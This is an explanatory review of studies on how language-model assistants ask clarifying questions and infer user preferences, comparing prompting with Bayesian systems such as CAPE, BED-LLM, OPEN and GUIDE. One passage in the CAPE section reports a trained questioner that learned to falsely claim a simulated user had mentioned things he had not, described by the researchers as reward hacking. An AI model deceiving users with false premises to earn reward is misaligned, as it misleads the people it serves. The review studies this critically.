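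People who write their own prompts tend to leave things out without noticing. Participants who described their taste in articles rated how well their description covered it at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test items and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example.

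The score rewards overconfidence. If a person would read 70% of a set of similar articles, predicting the correct probability of 0.7 for each one scores 0.58 on average, while predicting 1 scores 0.7. Answers that only make GPT-4 more confident can therefore raise its score. The paper also measured whether GPT-4 ranked accepted items above rejected ones, regardless of its confidence. The gains on this measure were smaller and much noisier, particularly for open questions. The experiment had no group that answered a fixed list of written questions, so it doesn't show whether adapting the questions to people's replies helped.

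### Closed questions, open questions and requests for detail

Closed questions are quicker to answer than open ones. *ProCompNav* (2026) tested both kinds with 20 people in a task where an agent searches for the particular object a user has in mind. The median reply took 2.7 seconds for a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds for an open one, and all 20 preferred the yes-or-no version. An open question therefore has to reveal about 3.4 times as much to be as informative per second of the user's time. In this task it probably didn't, since 89% of the open replies in Korean were three words or shorter. Simulated users wrote much longer replies, so tests with them may make open questions look better than they are.

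Describing a taste is harder than finding an object, and a closed question can only cover possibilities the model came up with. The GATE transcripts suggest, as a compromise, asking yes-or-no questions and letting users add to their answers, which can then reveal more than one bit of information. For example, when GPT-4 asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters, one participant replied that subdomains and underscores were fine but plus signs were not.

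A prompt can also instruct the model to follow up a short reply. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo et al., 2025; published in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026) tested this in a survey experiment with 1,800 people. The survey asked about national problems, the economy, news sources and jobs. One group answered ordinary survey questions. In another group, a chatbot could follow up each answer once, usually with a request such as "Could you be more specific?" The chatbots were based on GPT-3. Their developer had trained them on market research, but they had no training for this survey.

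These requests made answers to the opinion questions more specific, and people gave reasons more often. They also lengthened the average interview from three minutes to six. At the first question, they raised the dropout rate by two or three percentage points. Ratings of ease, frustration and satisfaction each got worse by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the true effect is probably larger because people who gave up never rated the survey. The chatbots followed up on at least 96% of the answers to each question, so the results show the effect of probing almost everyone and provide little evidence about whether a model can pick out the answers that need probing.

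Another group was asked to confirm the chatbot's interpretation of their answers. People agreed with 92% to 96% of these interpretations, depending on the question, while independent coders agreed with only 61% to 91%. People know what they meant better than a coder does, but they also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, when coders would have chosen it for 10% to 40% of answers (Barari et al.). Respondents tend to say yes, so an assistant that asks "Have I understood you correctly?" will often be told yes whether or not it has.

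### How many at once, and in what order

GPT-5 did far better on Huang and colleagues' logic puzzles when it asked one question at a time, but users may prefer to be interrupted only once. In *ProCompNav*, 14 of the 20 participants preferred to get their questions in a batch rather than throughout the search. With so few people, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

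Asking for several details at once saves time when the details are independent and the model can foresee that it will need them. *ClarEval* (2026) found that, among coding assistants, GPT-5-Coder needed 1.5 turns on average to clarify a request and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4, although Qwen was also good at finding the key questions. GPT-5-Coder would ask about the data type and the sort order together. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the data type, wait for the reply, and only later identify the sort order as missing. With personal preferences, it is harder to foresee which details will matter, so asking one question at a time is the safer default.

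The GATE prompt for articles tells the model to go for "breadth rather than depth" and not to treat any reply as complete. Li, Tamkin and colleagues never tested a version without this line. Asking broadly makes sense when preferences are largely separate, as in the Mumbai restaurant conversation, but the model should first ask any question whose answer determines whether other questions are relevant.

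Better evidence supports having the model study what it already has before it asks anything. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which tests coding agents on incomplete requests, Claude Sonnet models explored the existing code first and then asked roughly four questions. Qwen 3 asked six, learned about the same amount and performed no better. DeepSeek's questions were often so technical that users couldn't answer them. To learn personal preferences, a model could similarly start by reading earlier messages or attached documents, although *Ambig-SWE* didn't test that.

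### A worked example or written guidance

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, compared two additions to a prompt: an example of a good clarifying conversation, and written guidance on when to ask. Their benchmark, RegretBench, consists mainly of factual questions with several possible meanings. For example, a user may ask where Fort Amsterdam is, when several forts have that name. A simulated user has one of them in mind, and the model can ask up to five questions before it answers. Each conversation receives a reward:

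reward = success − token cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The deduction for tokens grows with the amount of text the model writes. Penalties apply, for instance, when the model asks a question that doesn't help separate the possible meanings or keeps asking after the meaning is clear.

Regret is the reward the model missed out on by not asking as well as a reference planner. This planner is a program that has a list of the possible meanings and of the questions that separate them, but has to ask to find out which meaning the user intends. To compare easy and hard requests, Ta and colleagues divide regret by the most that good questions could have added:

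normalised regret = (planner's reward − model's reward) / (planner's reward − reward for the best immediate answer)

Suppose the planner averages 0.90 on a request and an immediate answer averages 0.45. A model that asks one question too many and averages 0.75 has a regret of 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Its normalised regret is 0.15 / (0.90 − 0.45) = 0.33. A normalised regret of 0 means the model does as well as the planner, and 1 means it does no better than answering immediately.

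The test covered 13 models, three of them both with and without reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a normalised regret of 0.56, and GPT-4.1, a much older model that doesn't reason before answering, came close at 0.58. Both captured less than half of the possible benefit. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74% of the time, but it asked four questions on average and wrote so much that its normalised regret was 8.75. K2-V2 hardly ever asked and was right only 39% of the time.

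Ta and colleagues tried two prompt additions, an example conversation and written guidance, on two models. In the example conversation, the user asks about a City-County Building, the model asks which city, the user says Salt Lake City, and the model answers. The prompt also includes instructions not to repeat questions or list every possible meaning. The written guidance covers when to ask and when to answer. It overlaps with the example conversation because it includes short examples of good and bad behaviour.

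| Model | Addition to the prompt | Success | Questions asked | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | None | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.566 | 0.746 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Example conversation | 69.3% | 0.95 | 0.571 | 0.736 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Written guidance | 71.5% | 1.01 | 0.586 | 0.710 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.565 | 0.745 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Example conversation | 77.0% | – | 0.568 | 0.740 |
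| Llama 4 Maverick | Written guidance | 77.6% | 1.60 | 0.575 | 0.727 |

The missing figure is almost certainly a copying error in the paper. The paper gives Maverick exactly the same number of questions, cost and penalties as Qwen without any addition, and these don't add up to Maverick's reported reward.

Written guidance helped both models slightly. The example conversation made Qwen ask less, which saved text but lowered its success rate by almost two percentage points. Ta and colleagues write that such prompts can "fundamentally alter" how a model clarifies, which seems too strong. Guidance reduced Qwen's normalised regret by 0.04, while switching from Qwen to Gemini 3.1 Pro would reduce it by 0.18. Ta and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences.

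Neither addition was tested on preferences. The closest test compared three models with unmodified prompts on 377 product searches. Llama 4 Maverick had a normalised regret of 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01, so on average their questions brought no net benefit over an immediate recommendation. That result depends on how heavily the reward penalises each word the model writes, and a shopper making an expensive purchase might gladly accept a longer conversation.

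### Turn limits and stopping rules

CLIPR, a method for household assistants described in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), uses a prompt with a turn limit and a stop signal. The model receives about ten examples of the tasks it will face, each with several acceptable actions but no indication of which one the user prefers. The prompt states the maximum number of messages and instructs the model to learn every preference relevant to the examples, be direct and not repeat itself. When the model judges that it has learned enough, it ends its message with a fixed marker, and the software closes the conversation. Another prompt then turns the transcript into a numbered list of rules, such as that drinks should always be cold.

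Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR and GATE with a simulated user and four models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The table shows how often the models chose the user's preferred action, averaged over all four. In the column for solved examples, the prompt contained the example tasks and the user's choices, and the model asked no questions.

| Test | No information | Solved examples | GATE | CLIPR |
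|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50% | 83% | 64% | 83% |
| Tidying objects away | 28% | 38% | 34% | 48% |
| Fetching food and drink | 31% | 27% | 60% | 67% |

GATE still helps with newer models, but how much varies widely. Solved examples worked very well in the kitchen but not at all for fetching, where the user had a strict order of preference within each category, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. A few examples can easily miss most of that order, but the model can ask for all of it in a single question.

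After the initial conversation, CLIPR learns whether its choices were right, and it can ask more questions and revise its rules when accuracy drops. Its lead over GATE therefore doesn't show that its questioning prompt is better. Hyk and Saisubramanian didn't test the turn limit or the stop signal separately, and they give the limit as 10 messages in one place and 15 in another.

In another study, with 30 people, the assistant could ask up to five questions at the start. CLIPR chose correctly 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, compared with 70% for GATE, and 87% of the time on unfamiliar ones, compared with 85%. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately, but people readily confirm a chatbot's interpretation, so this is weaker support than it seems. When simulated users answered up to 15 questions on the same tasks, GATE scored 100%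 on familiar kinds and 96% on unfamiliar ones. GATE may therefore have scored lower in the human study because it had too little information, not because it stored that information poorly.

GATE also did better with 15 turns than with five on the three tests in the table. This makes sense for the kitchen test, because its simulated user follows 57 preference rules, far more than five questions can cover. But longer conversations don't always help, as *PrefDisco* showed when it forced models to ask a set number of questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success on software tasks levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share that users could answer fell. A sensible limit therefore depends on how many separate preferences the task involves. Allowing more questions also doesn't ensure that a model will ask them. The models in *PrefDisco* used fewer than two of their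 five turns.

With a stop signal, the model has to judge for itself whether it knows enough. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), when a programming request lacked one detail, the best model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, asked about it 27% of the time. When two details were missing, it asked about both only 8% of the time. Two independent chances of 27% would both succeed about 7% of the time, so the 8% figure may reflect the model's difficulty finding any missing detail, which more turns alone wouldn't fix, rather than a tendency to stop too soon.

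A more promising rule is to have the model compare the answers it would give after each likely reply from the user, and stop asking questions if those answers are all the same. Writing out this kind of comparison reduced errors in the formal puzzles of Li, Lin and colleagues, but nobody has yet tested the rule in open conversation about personal taste.

### Drafts for the user to correct

A prompt can also instruct the model to show a draft and invite corrections. This worked well with the simulated users in Tsaknakis and colleagues' study, but real people may read the draft less carefully, especially if the assistant has just asked them about their preferences.

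In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by missing a deadline for installation. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted a faulty one unchanged.

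They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. Someone who has just told the assistant who should install the lock may see that preference in the recommendation and assume that the installation date is right too. The recommendations also fit these people better, which may have made them less critical. Either way, a user's acceptance of a draft after a round of questions is poor evidence that the draft is right. Zheng and colleagues didn't test ways to make people check more carefully, such as putting the requirements next to the draft so that checking takes less effort.

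### An annotated prompt

The prompt below is for advice or writing tasks. It leaves out an example conversation because, in RegretBench, including one brought a small benefit but a lower success rate. Nobody has tested the prompt's lines together, and much of the evidence for individual lines comes from other kinds of task.

1. "Before you answer, ask me about preferences that would change your answer." Evidence: a warning about possible ambiguity made the search agents of Tao and colleagues ask more, although accuracy rose only modestly.
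2. "Don't ask about anything I've already told you or that you can find in what I've given you." Evidence, from the coding agents in *Ambig-SWE* only.
3. "Ask one short question at a time. Suggest possible answers, but let me reply in my own words." Evidence: people found closed questions quicker and easier, and GATE's yes-or-no questions did better than user-written prompts. Suggesting several answers instead of asking for a yes or no is a judgement.
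4. "Cover different subjects before you go into detail on any of them." Judgement: this fits individual conversations, but no experiment has isolated it.
5. "If I'm not sure what I like, show me two short examples that differ." Evidence: most of the shoppers studied by Saracay and colleagues could state a preference after seeing examples. Showing exactly two is a judgement.
6. "Before each question, work out how my likely replies would change your answer. If they wouldn't, stop asking." Evidence, from formal puzzles only.
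7. "Ask no more than five questions." Judgement: the right number depends on the task, and five is too few for someone setting up an assistant they will use every day.
8. "Then show me a draft with a list of the preferences and requirements it should meet, and ask me what to change." Evidence, from simulated users, that corrections help. The list is a judgement, as is asking what to change instead of whether the draft is right, which people would too readily answer with a yes.

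## Computing beliefs and questions outside the chat model

A developer can divide the work between a chat model and ordinary software. The software stores the belief about the user's preferences as a set of numbers and selects each question. The chat model puts the question into words, turns the reply into a form the software can use, and writes the final response. This division suits prompted models, which can usually generate sensible questions but often use the replies poorly.

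### The loop, with two types of user

Suppose half of an assistant's users are casual and half are formal. The software has data on how often each type wants jokes and definitions in an explanation, but not on which type a new user is.

| Type | Wants jokes | Wants definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 80% | 20% |
| Formal | 20% | 90% |

These figures make up the prior, the belief before the user has answered anything. Under this prior, a new user has a 50% chance of wanting jokes and a 55% chance of wanting definitions.

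The software then scores each possible question by how much information it would give about the user's type. Uncertainty about the type starts at 1 bit. If the software asks about definitions, 55% of users will say yes, and 82% of those are formal. The other 45% will say no, and 89% of those are casual. Uncertainty falls to 0.68 bits after a yes and 0.50 bits after a no, for an average of 0.60, so the question gives about 0.40 bits of information. The same calculation for jokes gives 0.28 bits, so the software asks about definitions.

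If the user says yes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each type:

P(type | reply) = P(type) × P(reply | type) / P(reply)

The probability of the formal type is now 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.55 = 0.82. The software can then lower its prediction about jokes from 50% to 0.82 × 20% + 0.18 × 80% = 31%, although nobody has mentioned jokes. It can ask about jokes next, which would yield another 0.17 bits about the type, or stop and predict a profile with definitions and no jokes.

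A simpler rule is to ask about the most uncertain attribute. Here that means asking about jokes first, because 50% is more uncertain than 55%. But the reply would reveal less about the user's type, and so less about other attributes that depend on it.

### CAPE

Bose and colleagues built this loop into CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their data come from four of the ten areas in *PrefDisco*, with 100 problems per area and 50 simulated users per problem. They removed attributes that appear in at least 10% of problems and those that fewer than three users care about, which helps explain why their profiles are so much shorter than the Hanoi flower arranger's. They trained CAPE on complete profiles for 80% of the problems and tested it on the other 20%.

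In the test, CAPE asks a passive user about five of 15 attributes. The user rates each one from 1 to 5 or reports no strong preference. Bose and colleagues tried a belief model with a few types of user, as in the example above, but linear regression worked better. Each attribute has its own regression, which predicts the user's rating from two inputs for each of the other 14 attributes: whether the user has rated it, and the rating. The regressions for all of the roughly 400 attributes have some 12,000 parameters in total, while each of the language models CAPE is compared with has eight billion.

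The table gives the normalised scores, where 0 is the generic response and 100 the oracle response.

| Method | Medicine (MedQA) | Mathematics (AIME) | Social situations (SocialIQA) | Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| CollabLLM | 20 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Population average | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
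| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

The population-average baseline uses the same average preferences for every user, without any questions, and still scores 72 to 82. CAPE's five questions add only four to six points. The baseline may score this high partly because the judge marks a response only on attributes the user cares about, so a response loses nothing by also catering to other people's tastes.

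The prompted model is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. It received a description of every attribute but no data on which preferences are common or tend to go together. It was also told to omit from the profile anything the conversation hadn't established, and the model that wrote the responses used neutral defaults for whatever the profile omitted. If a user cares about three of the 15 attributes, five questions chosen at random will find one of them on average.

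CAPE scores about 55 points higher than prompting, averaged over the four areas. The population average accounts for 50 of those points, so the comparison mostly shows the value of population data. A fairer test would give the same averages to a current chat model and let it ask its five questions.

Other researchers had trained CollabLLM, a copy of the same small model, to be a more active partner in conversation generally. Bose and colleagues trained a third copy, the reinforcement-learning model, on this task with an algorithm called GRPO. The reward was the judge's score for the final response.

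The paper's claim that CAPE needs "2.5× to over 15× fewer interactions" compares it with this last model, not a prompted one. CAPE needed 2.5 times fewer questions in mathematics and seven times fewer in medicine. In the other two areas, the trained model scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. But the trained model scored below the population average in every area except mathematics. A method that starts from that average is ahead before it asks anything, so the ratio reflects how badly the training went more than how well CAPE chooses its questions.

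### How much the choice of question matters in CAPE

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE without the correlations between attributes, so that a reply about one attribute didn't change its beliefs about the others. Its score stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions it asked. With the correlations, its score improved even when it picked questions at random.

For this task, which question the software asks matters far less than what it infers from the reply. Random questions did almost as well as chosen ones, coming within 0.01 of the best selection rule in all four areas on the judge's scale of 1 to 5. In mathematics they scored slightly higher than both the rule that always picks the most informative question and the rule that always picks the most uncertain attribute, though the differences are within the noise. By another measure, CAPE closed 24% of the gap with adaptive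 questions and 21% with random ones, a difference that amounts to saving one question per user.

CAPE's adaptivity was 39% to 62%, compared with 17% to 29% for the prompted model, 28% to 44% for CollabLLM and 0% to 28% for the reinforcement-learning model. CAPE's result needs the same caution, because in mathematics and social situations the selection rule that Bose and colleagues used for it draws at random from the better questions, which by itself raises adaptivity. In mathematics, CollabLLM adapted more than CAPE but scored only 26, because its questions cycled through general topics such as the user's background and how they like to learn.

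The reinforcement-learning model asked every user the same questions in mathematics, where it scored best. On one medical problem, it asked eight users first about hands-on verification, then storytelling, then error prevention. Bose and colleagues write that none of the eight cared about any of these, but their table lists error prevention among one user's preferences. They attribute the fixed sequence to the single reward at the end, which doesn't show which of the model's five questions helped. By contrast, a complete profile gives CAPE a correct answer for every attribute.

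They also trained a questioner to converse in ordinary language with a more cooperative simulated user, who added a sentence or two to each answer. The questioner learned to claim that the user had said things he hadn't. In one transcript, the user is a 39-year-old maker of stringed instruments from Kraków who needs help with a psychiatric case. All five questions begin by claiming that he has mentioned something, such as a liking for auditory repetition or a knowledge of complications from blood transfusions. A real person would probably object, but the simulated user never did. He usually replied that he had no strong preference or left the choice to the assistant. The questioner found neither of his two actual preferences, which were to have patterns in the symptoms pointed out and to go at his own pace.

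Bose and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to earn reward without doing the task. The transcript shows a false premise going unchallenged, but not how the habit raised the reward. Whether or not this is reward hacking, a model can't learn to avoid the habit by training against a simulated user that never objects.

### Letting the language model supply the possibilities

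CAPE needs data about other users, but some systems instead have a language model supply the information that the calculation needs. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) were early to argue that prompted models ask uninformative questions and therefore need many turns. In each of their 150 shopping tasks, a simulated shopper wants one of ten similar products, such as phone cases. Each product starts with a probability of 10%. GPT-4 proposes eight yes-or-no questions and judges which replies would be consistent with each product's description. The software then asks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty.

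All the methods picked the final product in the same way, so only the questions differed. Three questions chosen by the software led to better results than four ordinary GPT-4 questions. Asking one fewer question is a worthwhile improvement but a small one, given the paper's claim that prompted models need "a high number of user interactions". The ordinary prompt also told GPT-4 to play a product seller, which may not have brought out its best questions.

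Most tasks don't come with a list of ten possibilities, so *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write the list. In 20 Questions, the model proposes a varied batch of possible answers that fit the conversation so far. It then checks each one separately against every earlier reply, and the software discards any that conflict. The remaining candidates get equal probability. The check is necessary because even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that earlier replies had ruled out, and did so more often as the conversation grew longer.

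BED-LLM also allows for questions that have no clear answer. It scores each question as follows:

gain = uncertainty about the reply − average uncertainty about the reply if the target were known

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the target is a famous man born in the 20th century. There are 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether he is European. Knowing who he is would nearly always settle the answer, leaving only 0.17 bits, so the question provides 0.80 bits of information about his identity. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, but 0.88 would remain even if we knew who he was, so asking provides only 0.01 bits. A rule based only on how uncertain the answer is would score the two questions about equally.

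They tested six models from 2024 and earlier on three sets of 100 targets each: animals, celebrities and things. A language model gave the answers. The table shows the average success rate over the 18 combinations of model and set.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 30% |
| Prompting, with reasoning before each question | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier replies | 27% |
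| BED-LLM, but the language model picks from the proposed questions | 39% |
| BED-LLM, but counting only uncertainty about the reply | 58% |

BED-LLM beat prompting in all 18 combinations. Without the check against earlier replies, it did worse than prompting alone because its calculations started from the wrong candidates. The choice of question mattered much more than in CAPE. Success fell by 32 percentage points when the language model picked the question from the same kind of list. The choice probably mattered more because a player of 20 Questions has to isolate one target among thousands and gets no credit for coming close, while CAPE chooses from 15 attributes that partly predict one another.

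A person's taste in films is harder to identify than an animal. In a second test, the assistant could ask each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions before recommending ten films. BED-LLM again did better than prompting, but the version that counts only uncertainty about the reply did not. Many questions about taste are probably like the one about thrash metal, because even a full description of someone's preferences doesn't determine how they will answer.

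These calculations take a lot of computing. Judging eight questions against ten products requires at least 80 separate judgements per turn, and a longer list requires more. Unless the system makes these judgements in parallel, the user has to wait for all of them before seeing the next question.

### OPEN, and a test with real readers

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tests a system called OPEN on people choosing news articles. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. In the prior, the weight on each feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the weights on high-ranking features vary more between people. The software then considers every possible pair of imaginary articles with two features each, and picks the pair that would be most informative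 to ask about. GPT-4 turns this pair into a question and makes up an example of each article. The software updates the weights after each reply and uses them to predict which real articles the person would prefer.

About 40 people took part in each version of the experiment. They answered questions for five minutes and then picked one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. Handa and colleagues mixed the methods to test the software's belief and its choice of questions separately, and found that both helped. GPT-4's predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions were worse than OPEN's own. OPEN's predictions were also worse when people had answered GPT-4's questions, which asked them to choose between articles, instead of OPEN's.

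When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open questions worked far better than either kind of choice between articles. OPEN can't use open questions because its software can only process a choice between two options. The full version of OPEN still did better than GPT-4 with open questions, but the best system might combine open questions with a belief computed outside the chat model.

The measure also favours OPEN somewhat, because it counts each method's improvement over its accuracy before the first question. OPEN starts with no information about whether people like or dislike each feature, so its first predictions should be close to chance. GPT-4 can guess from the start which articles are popular, so it has less room to improve.

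The experiment also shows that GPT-4's wording helps. Some participants saw OPEN's questions as bare lists of features, without that wording. Their answers predicted their choices significantly less well, and one said they were "thoroughly confused". But a participant who answered GPT-4's open questions complained that it seemed to ignore much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Participants' own rankings of the ten features predicted their article choices poorly, so asking users to rank what matters to them cannot replace learning the weights from their choices.

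### PEBOL and GUIDE

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, which keeps a belief about how much the user would like each item rather than about attributes. In each turn, the software picks an item using Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best option in few trials. A language model then writes a short question about one aspect of that item, using the conversation so far to avoid repetition. This design doesn't need a fixed list of attributes, but the software can apply a reply about one aspect to other items only if something can judge which of them share that aspect.

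*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) compares OPEN and PEBOL with a newer system, also called GUIDE, that recommends investment portfolios. GUIDE takes its prior from a survey of American investors. A program looks for rules describing groups whose answers differ from the average, such as older investors who plan over a shorter period, and a developer can edit or reject each rule. During the conversation, GUIDE can add attributes that the client brings up. It can ask the client to compare portfolios, to say which of two attributes matters more, or to confirm a firm limit. It scores all three kinds of question on the same scale, by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about how the portfolios rank.

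Claude Sonnet 5 simulated five investors with hidden preferences, and each system recommended one of 75 portfolios after every turn. The table shows the average regret over 50 runs. Regret is how far the recommended portfolio falls short of the best one by the investor's own scoring rule, so lower is better.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
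| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| The same, with the survey prior | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| The same, with the survey prior and new attributes | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE, with all kinds of question | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Adding the survey prior alone made no difference to GUIDE's regret, which fell only when the system could also add attributes. Tiwari and colleagues credit GUIDE's good start to the two together, but they didn't test new attributes without the survey, so the prior may have contributed nothing. The extra kinds of question helped little in the early turns. With them, regret later rose from 0.038 to 0.081, while the version that only compares portfolios kept improving. GUIDE has a stopping rule that should end most conversations before then, but the researchers ran all 15 turns for the comparison.

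OPEN and PEBOL were at a disadvantage because they ran on GPT-5.4 mini, while GUIDE used the larger Claude Opus 4.7. The investors also began with an opening message. GUIDE can turn free text like this directly into evidence about their preferences, but OPEN is designed to learn only from choices.

The comparison with prompted models is more informative, because Tiwari and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.7 itself. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than the prompted models for two of the five investors, a young one who wanted growth and a retired one who wanted safety. They describe its performance for the other three as "competitive". The advantage of separate software may therefore be smaller with recent models than the tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o suggest, although one test with five invented investors is too little evidence to be sure.

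### Asking a language model for the prior

A new service has no survey and no complete profiles. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tried to fill this gap with a language model. For example, the model estimates how much a traveller in Switzerland would pay to save an hour, and how much extra they would pay to take an ordinary train instead of a proposed high-speed one if both took the same time and had the same fare. The software converts these amounts into the weights of a linear reward and updates the weights as it observes the traveller's choices, but it doesn't choose questions to ask.

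The test used seven existing datasets of real people's choices, on subjects from travel and cars to beer and credit cards. Qwen3-32B, an open model, supplied the priors for 100 people in each. Before seeing any of a person's choices, the system predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than one that started with no assumptions. In London travel data, the priors raised accuracy from 22% to 62%, while asking Qwen3-32B to predict the choices directly gave 44%. As the models saw more of each person's choices, direct prediction fell further behind the system on four of the seven datasets. This matches the failure to update that Qiu and colleagues found with simulated travellers.

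It takes only a little real data to do better than the language model's knowledge. Arcanjo and colleagues compared their language-model priors with priors based on surveys of different sizes. The language-model priors matched surveys of between about six and 40 participants when scored on the probabilities they gave to people's choices. When scored on accuracy, they matched surveys of six or fewer participants on every dataset except beer, where they matched a survey of about 65. A developer who can question a few dozen people about the actual task should usually do that instead of relying on a language model's prior.

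Most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task rather than of the person. On four of the seven datasets, accuracy was higher when the model received no personal details such as age or income. The model was also very overconfident. When the researchers asked it for a plausible range for each sum, they had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before the software could learn from people's choices at a normal speed. Choudhury and colleagues found similar overconfidence in 20 Questions, where models concentrated on a few candidates. Both groups therefore use the language model's suggestions but set the amount of uncertainty themselves.

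The sources of the prior and the kinds of user differ so much that the systems' results are hard to rank.

| System | Source of the prior | What the software looks for in a question | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Preference Inference, Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Equal odds on ten listed products | Least expected uncertainty about the product | GPT-4 as a shopper |
| OPEN, Handa and colleagues | Features that GPT-4 lists and ranks | Most information about the weights | About 40 people per version |
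| PEBOL, Austin and colleagues | A belief about each item | An item worth asking about | Simulated investors, in GUIDE's test |
| BED-LLM, Choudhury and colleagues | Candidates that a language model lists and checks | Most information, allowing for unclear replies | Language models |
| CAPE, Bose and colleagues | Complete profiles of other simulated users | Most information, or the most uncertain attribute | Passive simulated users |
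| GUIDE, Tiwari and colleagues | Investor survey, plus attributes from the conversation | Least expected uncertainty about the ranking | Simulated investors |
| Agentic-Priors, Arcanjo and colleagues | Trade-offs that a language model states | Chooses no questions | Recorded choices of real people |

OPEN is the only method in the table whose questions real people answered, and they answered for five minutes on a single subject.

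### What the design gives up

Software that calculates with attributes can learn only about the attributes it has. CAPE has 15 per task and treats each reply as a rating. If a user wants definitions only for the Latin terms, CAPE can record a 3 or a 5 for definitions, but it can't record the restriction to Latin terms. A prompted model can at least read the whole reply. Bose and colleagues leave handling replies in ordinary language and discovering new attributes to future work. GUIDE partly does both, but it accepts a new attribute only if it can link that attribute to data about the portfolios. If the data cover only risk, fees and returns, GUIDE can't add an attribute for a client's wish to avoid shares in a former employer.

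The data are a bigger obstacle. Simulated users can fill in a complete profile at once, but a company would have to ask real people about every attribute, including the many they have never thought about. The users in CAPE's data are also invented, and their preferences may be more strongly correlated than those of real people. If so, CAPE would infer less about a user's other preferences from each reply in practice, and much of its improvement over the population average depends on these inferences.

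A prior can also be wrong about a particular group. Suppose the software in the casual-or-formal example had learned its prior from a population in which only 10% of users are formal. A yes to definitions would then raise the probability of "formal" to 33% instead of 82%. If the same user also turned down jokes, it would reach 67%, compared with 95% under equal odds. A formal user would therefore have to answer more questions than a casual one to be understood equally well, and with a limit of five questions, some formal users would not reach that point.

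The correlations can also mislead. Of the users who want definitions, 31% also want jokes, but software that stops after one question will leave jokes out for everyone who wants definitions. If the two preferences are unrelated in another group of users, the software will be wrong about half of that group while estimating an error rate of only 31%. Bose and colleagues warn that such correlations may carry social biases.

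Software may also count the same evidence twice. The calculation in the example assumes that, within each type, one preference reveals nothing about another. Suppose the software asks about definitions and then about precise terminology, and everyone who wants one wants the other. The second yes adds no information, but the software would treat it as new evidence and raise the probability of "formal" from 82% to 95%. A more accurate model of which preferences occur together would avoid this, but it would need more data.

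Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a response relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct the inferences. This matters more than it would for an assistant that uses only what users say, because users may not notice a wrong inference. For example, someone who receives an explanation without jokes cannot tell that the software omitted jokes because of their answer about definitions.

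## Why chat training favours answering, and what retraining changes

A common explanation for why chat models answer too soon is that their training rewards it. The argument has three steps:

1. Developers train chat models on comparisons, in which a rater sees a request and two possible replies and picks the better one.
2. A question looks worse than a plausible answer at that point, because its benefit comes in the next turn, which the rater doesn't see.
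3. Training therefore makes the model more likely to guess what the user wants and less likely to ask.

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*. They pointed out that such training treats each reply as a separate task, so a model that doesn't know a traveller's tastes learns to give its best guess instead of finding out more. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) apply the argument to ambiguous factual questions. They call the argument speculation and test part of it.

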